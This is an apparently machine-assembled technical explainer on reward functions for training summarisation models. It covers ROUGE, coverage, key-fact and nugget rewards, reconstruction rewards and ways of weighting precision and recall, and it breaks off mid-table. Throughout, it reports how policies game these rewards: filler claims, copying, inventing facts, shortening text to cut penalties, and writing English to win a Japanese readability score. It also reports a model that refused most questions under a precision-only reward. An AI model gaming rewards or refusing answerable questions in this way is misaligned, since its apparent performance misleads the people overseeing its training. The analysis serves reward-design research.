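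## How does a reward decide which facts a summary should include?

A reward must measure recall to penalise a copied paragraph for the facts it omits, and measuring recall requires a standard for what the summary should include. Researchers have used human summaries, even coverage of the sources, lists of key facts, and a second model's attempt to rebuild the original text using the summary. A summary can score well by one of these standards and poorly by another.

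### Overlap with a human summary

The oldest method leaves the choice to whoever wrote the reference summary. ROUGE-L, a common version of ROUGE, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, even if other words come in between. If that sequence has LCS words, the score of a summary y against a reference y* is

$$\text{ROUGE-L } F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{LCS}(y, y^*)}{|y| + |y^*|}$$

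where |y| is the number of words in y. Suppose the reference reads "The warehouse fire killed 15 people on Tuesday". A summary with the same wording but a toll of 12 shares seven of the eight words and scores 0.88. "Fifteen died when a depot burned down on Tuesday" gets the toll right but shares only "on Tuesday", so it scores 0.24. A policy that trains on this reward learns the reference writer's phrasing, sometimes at the expense of the facts.

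*FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared automatic scores with human judgements of faithfulness on 2,246 news summaries. The correlation was 0.18 for ROUGE-L and 0.83 for the paper's own GPT-4-based checker. The comparison concerned unsupported content, so it doesn't show how well ROUGE detects omissions.

Some rewards still include ROUGE as a minor part. *MMLDSum-LLM* gives it a weight of 0.15, compared with 0.5 for coverage of keywords from the source. A program picks the keywords by extracting subjects, verbs and objects and keeping those that are distinctive of the document.

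### Even coverage of the sources

A reference of 260 words can't represent everything in ten articles. Parnell, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2022), in *A Multi-Document Coverage Reward for RELAXed Multi-Document Summarization*, therefore added a second term to a ROUGE-L reward, to make the policy draw on all its sources. For each document D, they calculated the share of the summary's words that belong to multi-word phrases also found in that document:

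$$\text{EFC}(y, D) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{f \in F(y,D)} |f|$$

Here F(y, D) is the set of shared phrases, known as extractive fragments, and |f| is the length of a phrase in words. The next step divides the mean of these values across the documents by their standard deviation. The result, v(y), is the inverse of the coefficient of variation, and it is high when the summary draws equally on every source. The coverage reward compares it with the same figure for the reference:

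$$r_{\text{cov}} = \frac{v(y) - v(y^*)}{v(y)} \times \frac{|y|}{|y^*|}$$

The first factor is zero when the summary is as even as the reference, and it approaches 1 as the summary becomes more even. The length factor is meant to stop very short summaries from earning high scores, but when the first factor is negative, it lets the policy reduce its penalty by writing less. A summary half as even as the reference gets −1 at full length but only −0.5 at half the length.

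Parnell and colleagues took BART-LED, a model for long inputs already trained by imitation, and trained it further with reinforcement learning on about 1,000 examples. They tested it on Multi-News and on WCEP, a collection from Wikipedia's current events pages with an average of 63.7 articles per summary. METEOR, in the table below, measures overlap with the reference, counting synonyms and different forms of a word as matches.

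| Training | Multi-News, ROUGE-1 | Multi-News, METEOR | WCEP, METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 46.89 | 29.61 | 29.04 |
| With ROUGE-L reward | 47.05 | 29.98 | 30.57 |
| With ROUGE-L and coverage reward | 47.23 | 30.53 | 32.21 |

The gains are small and depended on the training method. The table's results come from RELAX, a method that reduces the random noise in each update. With REINFORCE, a simpler method, both rewards left the model slightly worse than imitation on three of the four Multi-News scores, including METEOR. More training didn't help either, as average ROUGE on the Multi-News validation set rose from 29.84 to 30.09 after 1,000 examples but fell to 29.80 after 2,000.

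The reward spread the summaries' wording more evenly over the sources. The standard deviation of coverage fell from 0.08–0.09 to about 0.05, and coverage of the last document in each set rose most. But all these scores count words, so they can't show whether the summaries contained more of the important facts.

Even coverage is also a doubtful goal when one source contains little information. Suppose Source C, the city's statement about the warehouse fire, is short. A 50-word reference takes 20 words from Source A, 20 from B and 10 from C, with no overlap, and v is 2.9. A summary of the same length that takes 17, 17 and 16 words has a v of 28.9 and a coverage reward of 0.9. To find six more words in Source C, the policy may have to copy the mayor's condolences, and it has to drop six words about the fire.

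Irrelevant sources, such as the stray archive notices in Multi-News, make this worse. If one of the three "articles" in a set is an archive notice, the reward is highest when a third of the copied text comes from the notice.

### Lists of key facts

A list of key facts avoids this problem because a source with nothing important to say adds nothing to the list. In *FineSurE*, a key fact is a short sentence with one piece of information and at most two or three entities. A language model receives the list and the summary, decides for each key fact whether the summary implies it, and gives the numbers of the matching sentences. Two scores follow:

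$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{key facts that match a sentence}}{\text{all key facts}} \qquad \text{conciseness} = \frac{\text{sentences that match a key fact}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

Completeness is the same as factual recall. If a three-sentence summary covers three of four key facts and one of its sentences matches none of them, its completeness is 75% and its conciseness is 67%.

Where possible, people write the list of facts a summary should include, since they know what matters in fields such as medicine or sales. Otherwise a language model can derive the list from the reference summary, but the list will then have the same faults as the reference. Some Multi-News references contain facts that no source supports, and a policy would lose recall if it left those facts out and precision if it included them.

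In *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking*, Liu, Ding and Henao (2026) trained models on completeness and conciseness scores with a ranking loss instead of reinforcement learning. The model assigns a probability to each of several summaries of the same text, and the loss penalises every pair in which the lower-scoring summary is more probable. Raising one score tended to lower the other, so the researchers trained the model to favour completeness, conciseness or a balance of both, depending on the prompt.

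Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs*, designed a reward for reinforcement learning around such a list. Their setting is answering questions with the help of a search engine. For an answer y to a question q, with key facts, or nuggets, r₁ to r_k and weights w₁ to w_k, the reward is

$$R(q, y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i \, V(q, y, r_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

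where V is the verifier's judgement of whether the answer contains the nugget. Nuggets are either "vital", meaning that the answer must include them, or "okay", meaning useful but not essential.

A language model finds the nuggets by reading each retrieved passage, changing a name or a condition in the query, and searching again until it finds nothing new. It then extracts facts of about 10 to 20 words, discards those with no clear connection to the question, merges duplicates and assigns the weights. The long search is meant to correct a bias in older lists, for which human assessors read only the top-ranked results and missed nuggets further down. A summariser's sources are fixed, so a trainer can skip the search and extract nuggets from every document.

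Ma and colleagues verify a long answer by splitting it into paragraphs. The verifier labels each nugget as supported, partially supported or not supported by each paragraph, and the nugget keeps its best label. A nugget can get only partial credit if its information is split between paragraphs, for example if one mentions that people were evacuated and another gives the number. Ma and colleagues trained a verifier with 4 billion parameters that performed about as well as one with over 200 billion, which matters when every training step involves many summaries.

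They also argue that nuggets make the reward hard to hack, since the policy has to state the right information to earn it. But the formula subtracts nothing for irrelevant or false sentences, so a policy could raise its reward by writing down everything in the sources. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports nugget density alongside recall. Density is the number of covered nuggets divided by the number of sentences, so it falls when a text gets longer without covering more.

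### Matching facts to the text

Even with a perfect list of facts, the scorer has to detect which ones the summary states. A search for the word "evacuation" would miss the one described in "Firefighters cleared 300 residents from the surrounding streets" and wrongly find one in "the owner had never held an evacuation drill".

*LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) gives a similar example about European film directors. The reference answer names Federico Fellini, while the generated answer uses only his nickname, "Il Maestro". The generated answer also spells Ryszard Bolesławski's name differently, and the "Bergman" it mentions is Ingmar Bergman's son. A program that looks for exact names would miss the two real matches and could accept the false one.

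Putting all the key facts and all the generated facts into one long prompt caused other errors. The model often linked facts that merely shared a topic, and sometimes it matched a key fact to itself instead of to anything in the answer. LongRecall breaks the task into steps:

1. It splits the answer into facts that make sense on their own.
2. For each key fact, it picks out the few generated facts with the most similar wording.
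3. A language model checks whether one of these, or several together, entail the key fact.
4. If none do, it looks for facts with a similar meaning and checks again.

The table gives each method's F1 score, from 0 to 1, for identifying matches. QAMPARI contains lists of names with evidence for each, and ExpertQA contains paragraphs of specialist prose.

| Method | QAMPARI | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|
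| Word overlap | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| One long prompt (Gemini 1.5 Flash) | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| LongRecall (Gemini 1.5 Flash) | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| LongRecall (Qwen 2.5, 32B) | 0.91 | 0.55 |

Another language model, Llama 3.3, provided the correct labels in this test, and it had agreed closely with the majority of human annotators on a smaller sample. On ExpertQA, which is more like a summary than QAMPARI is, the best version found only 44% of the true matches. If that version were the scorer, a policy would get no credit for more than half of the key facts it correctly included.

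Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a match. One generated answer described where the town of Pittston lies but left out Luzerne County, which the reference mentioned. The human annotators accepted the answer, but the language models did not. The models were stricter in most of the disagreements. A policy trained with a strict scorer learns to include every qualifying detail, which leaves less space for other facts.

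### Giving some facts more weight

Plain recall gives the death toll and last year's fine the same weight. Evaluators of question answering have long distinguished between "vital" and "okay" nuggets. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, trace a finer scale, based on several assessors' ratings of each nugget's importance, to work from 2006.

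Jafari and colleagues replace the assessors with a language model. It rates each key fact f from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question (r) and for salience (s), meaning how central the fact is to the topic. The importance of the fact and the weighted recall are

$$\text{imp}(f) = \alpha\,\frac{r-1}{4} + \beta\,\frac{s-1}{4} \qquad \text{recall}_w = \frac{\sum_{\text{stated } f} \text{imp}(f)}{\sum_{\text{all } f} \text{imp}(f)}$$

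A fact with the lowest rating on both scales has a weight of zero, so a summary is not penalised for omitting it. Jafari and colleagues use these ratings to evaluate models, not to train them. They found that models cover the few most important facts better than the full set.

In the warehouse fire example, suppose the model gives both death tolls a 5 on each scale and the other four facts a 2. With α and β both equal to 1, each toll has a weight of 2 and each other fact a weight of 0.5, so the tolls make up two thirds of the total weight. Summary 1 states the fire and the toll of 12, so its recall is 2.5 / 6, or 0.42, compared with 0.33 under equal weights.

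That calculation assumes the list contains both tolls. Someone who thinks a list should have only one death toll might keep 12, because two sources report it, or 15, because it is later and official.

| | Equal weights, both tolls | Weighted, both tolls | Weighted, only the toll of 12 | Weighted, only the toll of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary 1 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Summary 2 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
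| Summary 3 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

When both tolls are on the list, the weights give Summaries 2 and 3 different scores, which plain recall cannot do. The weights also magnify any mistake in the list. Summary 1's recall is five times as high when the list has the toll of 12 as when it has the toll of 15, though the summary's text is the same. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that conflicting evidence can distort their estimates of recall.

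### Repetition as a sign of importance

The simplest way to rate facts without a judge is to count how many sources report each one. Journalists tend to repeat what matters, but counting also favours the consensus. Only the Tuesday fire and the toll of 12 appear in more than one source, so a list of repeated facts contains just those two, and Summary 1 has a recall of 1.00. The list omits the evacuation, the fine, the investigation and the city's figure because only one source reports each. The count also overstates the support for the toll, since Source B repeats Source A's figure.

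In *DoGMaTiQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared repetition with other ways of choosing key facts. They had a language model write questions and answers from news documents in several languages, merged equivalent questions, and kept 20 per topic. They then used these lists to score 59 report-writing systems on 16 topics and compared the resulting ranking with one based on human-written lists.

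The 20 most repeated questions gave a rank correlation of 0.69, and 20 questions chosen at random gave 0.74. With so few topics the difference may be chance, but choosing the most repeated questions clearly didn't help. The best method was a classifier, which gave 0.90. It used 19 criteria, such as how relevant a question was and how well it fitted the reader's background and goals. Its training examples included questions that people had written, so it had learned something about how people choose questions.

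Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the questions in those comparisons. When Llama 3.3 wrote them instead, all three correlations were between 0.44 and 0.51, and the classifier did slightly worse than random choice.

As with FActScore, a metric that ranks systems well isn't necessarily a good reward for GRPO. *DoGMaTiQ* scores varied widely on individual topics and matched the human-based scores well only when averaged over many topics. If the list for one set of sources omits the evacuation, every summary in the group that mentions it gets no reward for those words.

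One step in the procedure is a particular problem when sources disagree. After the questions are merged, a language model removes answers that seem implausible or contradict the others. For "How many people died in the fire?", the sources give 12, 12 and 15, so the model may well delete 15 as an error. A summary that reports only 15, the city's figure, would then get no credit for the death toll.

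### A model's sense of importance

If counting sources is unreliable, a trainer can have a language model choose or rate the facts, as Ma, Jafari and their colleagues do. That works only if the model's ratings reflect what readers consider important.

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how much importance models give to information by what they keep in short summaries. Thirteen models summarised medical abstracts, meeting transcripts and sections of scientific papers in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. The researchers drew up questions that summaries in each field typically answer, such as which condition a trial treated, and tracked how much of each answer remained at each length. A model must have given higher priority to information it kept in 10 words than to information it included only at 200.

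The same model made similar choices about what to include when it summarised a text again, and models from different companies largely agreed. But when the models rated the importance of each question from 1 to 5, their ratings did not match what they had kept in their summaries. The choices in the summaries also correlated only weakly with the ratings of 18 specialists.

A serious objection to rating facts by prompting a model is that a policy trained on those ratings may learn priorities that its readers don't share and its earlier summaries didn't reflect. Agreement between several models doesn't rule this out, because they may all share the same mistaken priorities.

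Another risk is that scores may be inflated when related models write the list and the summaries. Ten of the 59 systems in the *DoGMaTiQ* test came from a report generator that works from its own nuggets, which Llama had written. When Llama also wrote the evaluation list, these systems scored much higher than the human-written lists would justify. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, by the generator's designers, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), reports a similar concern about citations. Checking drafts with the evaluator's own prompts raised the share of supported citations from 60% to 93%, and the designers suspect that part of the gain came from this overlap. A trainer can reduce the risk by having a different family of models write the list.

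### Rebuilding hidden text from the summary

A reward can also work without a list. *SUMONE* scores a summary by how well another model can use it to reconstruct parts of the original. Its summaries condense an AI agent's history, a long record of searches, commands and results, into notes that let the agent continue its work.

A program cuts the history into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides half of them at random. A second model, which does not change during training, reads the summary and the visible blocks and tries to write the hidden ones. A judge then compares each reconstructed block with the original. Its precision pᵢ is the share of the reconstruction that the original supports, and its recall rᵢ is the share of the original that the reconstruction recovers. With n hidden blocks, the reward for a summary S is

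$$R(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (r_i + p_i) - \lambda\,\frac{|S|}{L_{\max}}$$

where L_max is the maximum length. The best value of λ was 0.1, so a summary of maximum length loses only 0.1 out of a possible 2. Hiding half the blocks worked better than hiding a quarter, when the second model could rely too much on the visible text, or three quarters, when the task became too hard.

The researchers compared this reward with one in which a judge simply grades the summary. Both versions started from the same 2-billion-parameter model and used the same training data. The table gives the agent's results on web research (DeepSearchQA) and programming tasks (SWE-bench Verified), and also results on questions about past conversations (LongMemEval-S).

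| | Web research | Programming | Past conversations | Past conversations: changed facts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, no summary | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Summariser without extra training | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Trained on a judge's grade | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Trained on reconstruction | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Reconstruction was better on both agent tasks and on past conversations overall, but much worse on questions about facts that had changed during the conversations, scoring 0.43 against 0.71. That weakness could matter for news, where a later death toll replaces an earlier one.

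Nobody has yet shown that reconstruction works on sets of news articles, but its formula suggests that it would give the most credit to facts that appear in only one source, whereas repetition favours other facts. If the hidden block is Source A's report of 12 deaths, the second model can copy the figure from Source B, so the summary earns almost nothing for including it. If the hidden block is B's report of the evacuation, only the summary can supply the missing fact. The summary is also needed for the city's toll of 15, because a model that sees only A and B would probably reconstruct it as 12.

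The reward would give that credit whether or not the facts are important. The name of the city's press officer appears in only one source and is hard to guess, so a summary would earn credit for including it. The length penalty forces the policy to leave something out, but it does not favour keeping the evacuation over the press officer's name.

### Predicting what the reader will need

The missing element is the reader. Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, argue that training a summariser to reconstruct the surface of a text loses information about what someone will later want from it. They reward a summary for making the answers to later questions easier to predict. If Y is the answer and z the summary, the main part of the reward is

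$$\log \frac{q(Y \mid z)}{q(Y)}$$

where q is the probability that a separate model, the critic, gives to the answer. If the critic gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 without the summary and 0.8 with it, the reward is ln 4, or 1.39. Dividing by q(Y) means that the summary gets no credit for answers the critic could have guessed anyway.

By itself, this reward encourages fabrication. The summariser is never shown the questions or answers, but it can learn what answers tend to look like. If most questions about warehouse fires have "an electrical fault" as the answer, giving that cause in the summary will often make the right answer more probable, even when the sources describe the cause as under investigation. Jeong and colleagues therefore add a second term that rewards the summary for containing information about the text the model has just read. This term is a kind of reconstruction,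 since it is high when the summary makes the text easier to predict.

They report that the combination outperformed other training methods on reading scientific papers and on long conversations, where the researchers could generate questions or user goals in advance. It is harder to anticipate what news readers will want to know. An insurer would want to know about the owner's fine, while a neighbour would want to know about the evacuation. A trainer who writes questions for only one of them is choosing which fact the summary can leave out.

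## How are precision and recall combined in one reward?

Most rewards combine precision and recall because a policy trained on precision alone learns to write little, while training on recall alone encourages it to include anything that might be on the list of reference facts. These rewards usually also include terms for length or relevance. The formula and its weights determine how heavily the reward penalises an invented fact compared with a missing one, and a small change in a weight can reverse the ranking of two summaries.

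A reward for precision alone is hard to fix by adding penalties. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from retrieved documents, and rewarded only faithfulness to those documents. This reward favoured copying. A KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but the answers became shorter and emptier and the model refused more questions. A penalty on copying reduced it, but the model then declined 64.5% of the questions.

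A reward based only on recall doesn't penalise false facts. A policy that can't determine whether 12 or 15 people died in a warehouse fire could therefore write both figures, along with 13 and 14.

Requiring both scores rules out these strategies, but a policy can still paste the three reports of the fire one after the other. Every claim then has a source and every key fact is present, so precision, recall and F1 are all 1.00. Only a length limit or a relevance test can lower that score.

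*SUMONE* adds the precision and recall scores, so perfect precision can make up for very low recall. Using F1 instead would prevent this.

### F1 of claims as the whole reward

The most direct design uses claim-level F1 as the whole reward. In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to turn conversations between doctors and patients into clinical notes. GPT-4o extracted a list of claims from each conversation before training, and from each generated note during training. The reward was ten times F1, with the conversation as the source and the list extracted from it as the key facts.

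After training, precision rose from 0.84 to 0.90 and recall from 0.65 to 0.69 on held-out conversations. On a second collection not used in training, precision rose from 0.89 to 0.91 and recall from 0.65 to 0.70. Because the same scoring tool produced both the rewards and these results, an independent check is stronger evidence. GPT-5 compared notes from before and after training and preferred the later ones for completeness and brevity. It also counted fewer hallucinations in them, but its preferences on overall factuality were almost evenly split.

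Jhaveri and colleagues also tried setting the reward to zero whenever F1 was below 0.6. With this cut-off, training reached about the same scores in two passes through the data instead of three. But the cut-off can also reinforce invented facts more strongly, as the warehouse summaries show. Their version of GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. Without the cut-off, Summary 2, which has three inventions, has an advantage of +0.3. With it, Summary 1's reward drops from 5 to 0, which lowers the mean and raises Summary 2's advantage to +2.0, so the update favours the three inventions about six times as strongly.

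### Matching topics instead of facts

The best-documented combined reward for multi-document summarisation compares topics. Li and colleagues, who trained on Multi-News and Multi-XScience, first considered the entailment metric SummaC, but found that it sometimes gave copied text higher scores than the human reference summaries.

Their topic-F1 reward works as follows. Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, lists the main topics of each source as words or short phrases, ten per article for Multi-News and five per abstract for Multi-XScience. It also lists five topics for each summary the policy writes. A smaller model turns every topic into a vector e, and the similarity of source topic i and summary topic j is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

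$$M_{ij} = \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{|e_i|\,|e_j|}$$

With n source topics and m summary topics, coverage and precision are

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j M_{ij} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_i M_{ij}$$

Coverage compares each source topic with the closest summary topic, and precision compares each summary topic with the closest source topic. Each document's score is the harmonic mean of the two, and the reward is the average score over all documents. Li and colleagues got better results this way than by merging the topics of all the documents first.

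An invented example shows what the reward can't detect. Suppose Source A has three topics and each summary has two, one of which is always "warehouse fire". The table gives the similarities.

| Source topic | "warehouse fire" | "owner fined" | "owner jailed" | "Tuesday blaze" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse fire | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Death toll | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Owner fined | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

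A summary scores 0.91 if its other topic is "owner fined", 0.79 if it is "owner jailed", and 0.71 if it is "Tuesday blaze", which leaves the owner out. The policy therefore gets a higher reward for falsely saying that the owner was jailed than for not mentioning him. A wrong death toll may not lower the reward, since 12 deaths and 15 deaths both belong to the topic "death toll".

Averaging over documents also has a drawback, because the reward is highest for topics that all the sources share. The evacuation appears only in Source B, so including it lowers the summary's topic precision against A and C. Counting how many sources report a fact would favour shared content in a similar way.

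### What the topic reward achieved

The policy in these experiments was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. Each ROUGE score in the table is the geometric mean of scores from three versions of ROUGE.

| | Multi-News: ROUGE | Multi-News: topic coverage | Multi-News: topic precision | Multi-XScience: ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 0.5B | 14.3 | 0.513 | 0.622 | 11.2 |
| Untrained, 7B | 19.9 | 0.538 | 0.672 | 13.3 |
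| Reward model of human preferences | 15.6 | 0.492 | 0.583 | 10.3 |
| Topic-F1 reward | 20.2 | 0.540 | 0.676 | 13.9 |
| Imitation of references | 23.2 | 0.529 | 0.665 | 17.7 |
| ROUGE reward | 21.6 | 0.533 | 0.670 | 17.4 |
| Topic-F1 and ROUGE rewards | 23.4 | 0.543 | 0.683 | 17.7 |

The small model caught up with one 14 times its size without using any reference summaries. All the rewards in the table included a term for length, but length alone probably doesn't explain the gain, since the model trained on human preferences with the same term improved by only 1.3 points on Multi-News and got worse on Multi-XScience.

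GPT-4.1 preferred the topic-trained model's Multi-News summaries to the untrained model's in 79 or 69 of 100 cases, depending on which summary it read first. It was told to judge topical relevance, which the reward measures. Two of the researchers also read 200 summaries and found none that simply repeated topic words. The study did not test whether the sources support the summaries' claims.

Li and colleagues also trained versions on coverage alone and on precision alone:

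| Reward | Multi-News: ROUGE | Coverage | Precision | Multi-XScience: ROUGE | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic-F1 | 20.9 | 0.542 | 0.681 | 13.9 | 0.558 | 0.567 |
| Coverage only | 20.3 | 0.543 | 0.671 | 13.0 | 0.554 | 0.555 |
| Precision only | 20.7 | 0.534 | 0.682 | 13.4 | 0.545 | 0.578 |

They conclude that F1 gives a better balance, but the three rewards led to nearly the same scores. On Multi-News, the ROUGE differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the precision-only model. On Multi-XScience, rewarding coverage alone produced slightly lower coverage than rewarding F1.

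This may be because the reward assigns every summary five topics, regardless of length. Deleting a doubtful sentence doesn't shrink the divisor of topic precision, and adding sentences doesn't increase the number of topics used to calculate coverage. The length term also discouraged very short and very long summaries. The experiment therefore doesn't show that claim-level precision or recall would be safe to use alone.

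### Length terms and weights

In early trials without control over the number of tokens, some of the summaries were five times as long as intended. Li and colleagues therefore added a score for length, where L is the summary's length in tokens and L* the target:

$$R_{\text{len}} = \exp\left(-\frac{|L^* - L|}{L^*}\right)$$

A summary of the right length gets 1, one half as long gets 0.61 and one twice as long gets 0.37. The penalty for brevity is limited. Even an empty summary would get 0.37, so the topic score has to prevent empty summaries.

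The two scores then need weights. In GRPO, a score affects the update only through its differences within a group, so one that varies a lot can drown out another that hardly varies. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked this out for sums of rewards. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is very large, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is

$$\text{corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}}$$

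where σ is a reward's standard deviation. Suppose the topic score has a deviation of 0.02 and the length score 0.20. If a trainer simply adds them, the correlation with the advantage is 0.10 for topics and 0.995 for length. The policy would learn to hit the target length and little else.

In a translation experiment in the same study, Ichihara and colleagues trained models on the sum of an accuracy score and a score for how readable the Japanese text was. When asked for easily readable Japanese, one model wrote simple English and still received a readability score of 0.99.

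Li and colleagues avoid this by dividing each weight by the reward's standard deviation, which they measure on about 5% of the training data. They then double the weight of the topic score and scale the weights to add up to 1:

$$w_r = \frac{f_r/\sigma_r}{\sum_k f_k/\sigma_k} \qquad f_{\text{topic}} = 2,\; f_{\text{len}} = 1$$

In the example, the weights become 0.95 for topics and 0.05 for length, and the correlations become 0.89 and 0.45. The large gap between the nominal weights only makes up for the difference in spread.

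The deviations can change during training, so Ichihara and colleagues recalculate them in every group. *GDPO* (2026) also normalises each reward separately before adding them, which preserves a difference that GRPO removes. Suppose a group has two summaries and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. GRPO gives the better summary the same advantage whether it scores higher on both rewards or on only one, because it divides by the deviation of the total. With separate normalisation, the advantage is twice as large when the summary scores higher on both.

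For factual rewards, this remedy carries the same risk as GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If the summaries in a group have almost the same precision, one mistake by the verifier can count as much as a large difference in recall.

### Precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a reward that needs neither a list of key facts nor a target length. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to reason step by step before writing long answers from memory. VeriScore checked the claims in each answer. The original program takes about two minutes per answer, so they wrote a parallel version that takes less than five seconds. If F is the number of supported claims and T the number of all claims, the reward is

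$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,W$$

The term W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the one the model gave before training, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

Each term is there to prevent a way of gaming the reward. Rewarding precision alone encourages shorter and shorter answers. The logarithmic term counters this by rewarding more facts, though each additional fact increases the reward by less.

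But a model can also add irrelevant detail. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" The model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The judge's comparison is meant to discourage such filler claims, which are true and supported but irrelevant to the question.

The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the answer over the original model's.

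| | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| With detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| With relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| With both | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| With both, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

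The main result, a gain of 23.1 points in precision and 23% in supported claims, comes from the version that Chen and colleagues recommend most. That version sets λ = 0, which removes the term for detail from the reward.

Even when only precision was rewarded, the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, while the total number of claims fell from about 46 to 40. Part of the reason may be the 1 in the divisor of F/(T+1). *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) points out that this formula still favours longer answers of equal precision, though its much shorter training run did not reproduce the gains. A fully supported answer gets 0.50 with one claim, 0.91 with ten and 0.97 with thirty. This discourages one-sentence answers but makes little difference at the lengths in the table.

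The win rates are the stronger argument for the full formula. Adding the detail term without the relevance term gave the best precision in the table and many supported claims, so a trainer who looked only at precision and recall would have chosen this version. But it also had the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues looked at the answers and found general statements that were true but had little to do with the question.

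### Scoring the warehouse summaries

The same formula can score a summary if "supported" means supported by the sources. Without the relevance term, the three summaries of the fire score as follows.

| | F | T | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary 1 (short and accurate) | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Summary 2 (three inventions) | 5 | 8 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Summary 3 (one distortion) | 5 | 6 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 1.07 |

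Summary 3 always ranks first. With λ = 0, Summary 1, which is short and accurate, beats Summary 2, which contains three invented facts. The order reverses when λ exceeds about 0.16, the value at which Summary 2's gain on the second term, λ(log 6 − log 3) or 0.69λ, equals its loss of 0.11 on the first. F1 also ranks Summary 2 above Summary 1, so at λ = 0 this reward penalises invented facts more than F1 does.

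Filler can reduce the penalty for an error under either reward. If Summary 3 adds five supported but trivial claims, such as the name of the city's press officer, its score at λ = 0 rises from 0.71 to 0.83, although it still falsely says that the owner was sent to jail. Its F1 rises from 0.83 to 0.87, because the false claim is now one of 11 instead of one of six. With F1, recall limits how much the policy can gain this way. The logarithm has no upper limit, so with λ above zero every further piece of filler increases the reward.

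### A checklist and a truthfulness score

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, by Li, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu (2025), combines a list of facts with a separate check on everything else. Its models also answer questions from memory. The method is meant to make a model state more of what it already knows and less of what it doesn't.

They build the list, which they call a checklist, before training:

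1. The untrained model answers each question eight times.
2. Another model extracts the claims from all eight answers.
3. A verifier checks each claim against ten Wikipedia passages.
4. The supported claims, less duplicates and unimportant ones, become the checklist, which has about 11 items on average.

During training, a verifier labels every item on the checklist as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. With C, X and M for the three counts, the scores are

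$$R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{C}{C+X+M} \qquad R_{\text{precision}} = \frac{C}{C+X}$$

This precision covers only facts on the checklist, so an invention about anything else doesn't lower it. A second model, trained on supported and refuted claims, therefore estimates how likely each claim in the answer is to be true, and the average is the truthfulness score. It looks nothing up, and on a balanced test it was right about 83% of the time. The factual part of the reward is

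$$\kappa R_{\text{recall}} + \gamma R_{\text{precision}} + \mu R_{\text{truth}} \qquad \kappa + \gamma + \mu = 1$$

Smaller terms cover general quality, format and length. The length penalty is zero up to 850 tokens and then falls steadily to −1 at 2,048, so unlike the length score for the topic reward, it doesn't lower the reward for short answers. Scoring requires no search during training, so it took 127 seconds per step, compared with 1,056 for FActScore. Preparing the checklists and models took about 20 hours and was done only once.

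The table shows how the weights affected a 14-billion-parameter model. Recall, precision and F1 come from LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, where recall is measured against a target of 32 supported claims. The win rate against the untrained model comes from LongFact.

| κ (recall) | γ (checklist precision) | μ (truthfulness) | Recall | Precision | F1 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
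| Untrained | | | 0.661 | 0.435 | 0.511 | – |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.678 | 0.424 | 0.508 | 95.0% |
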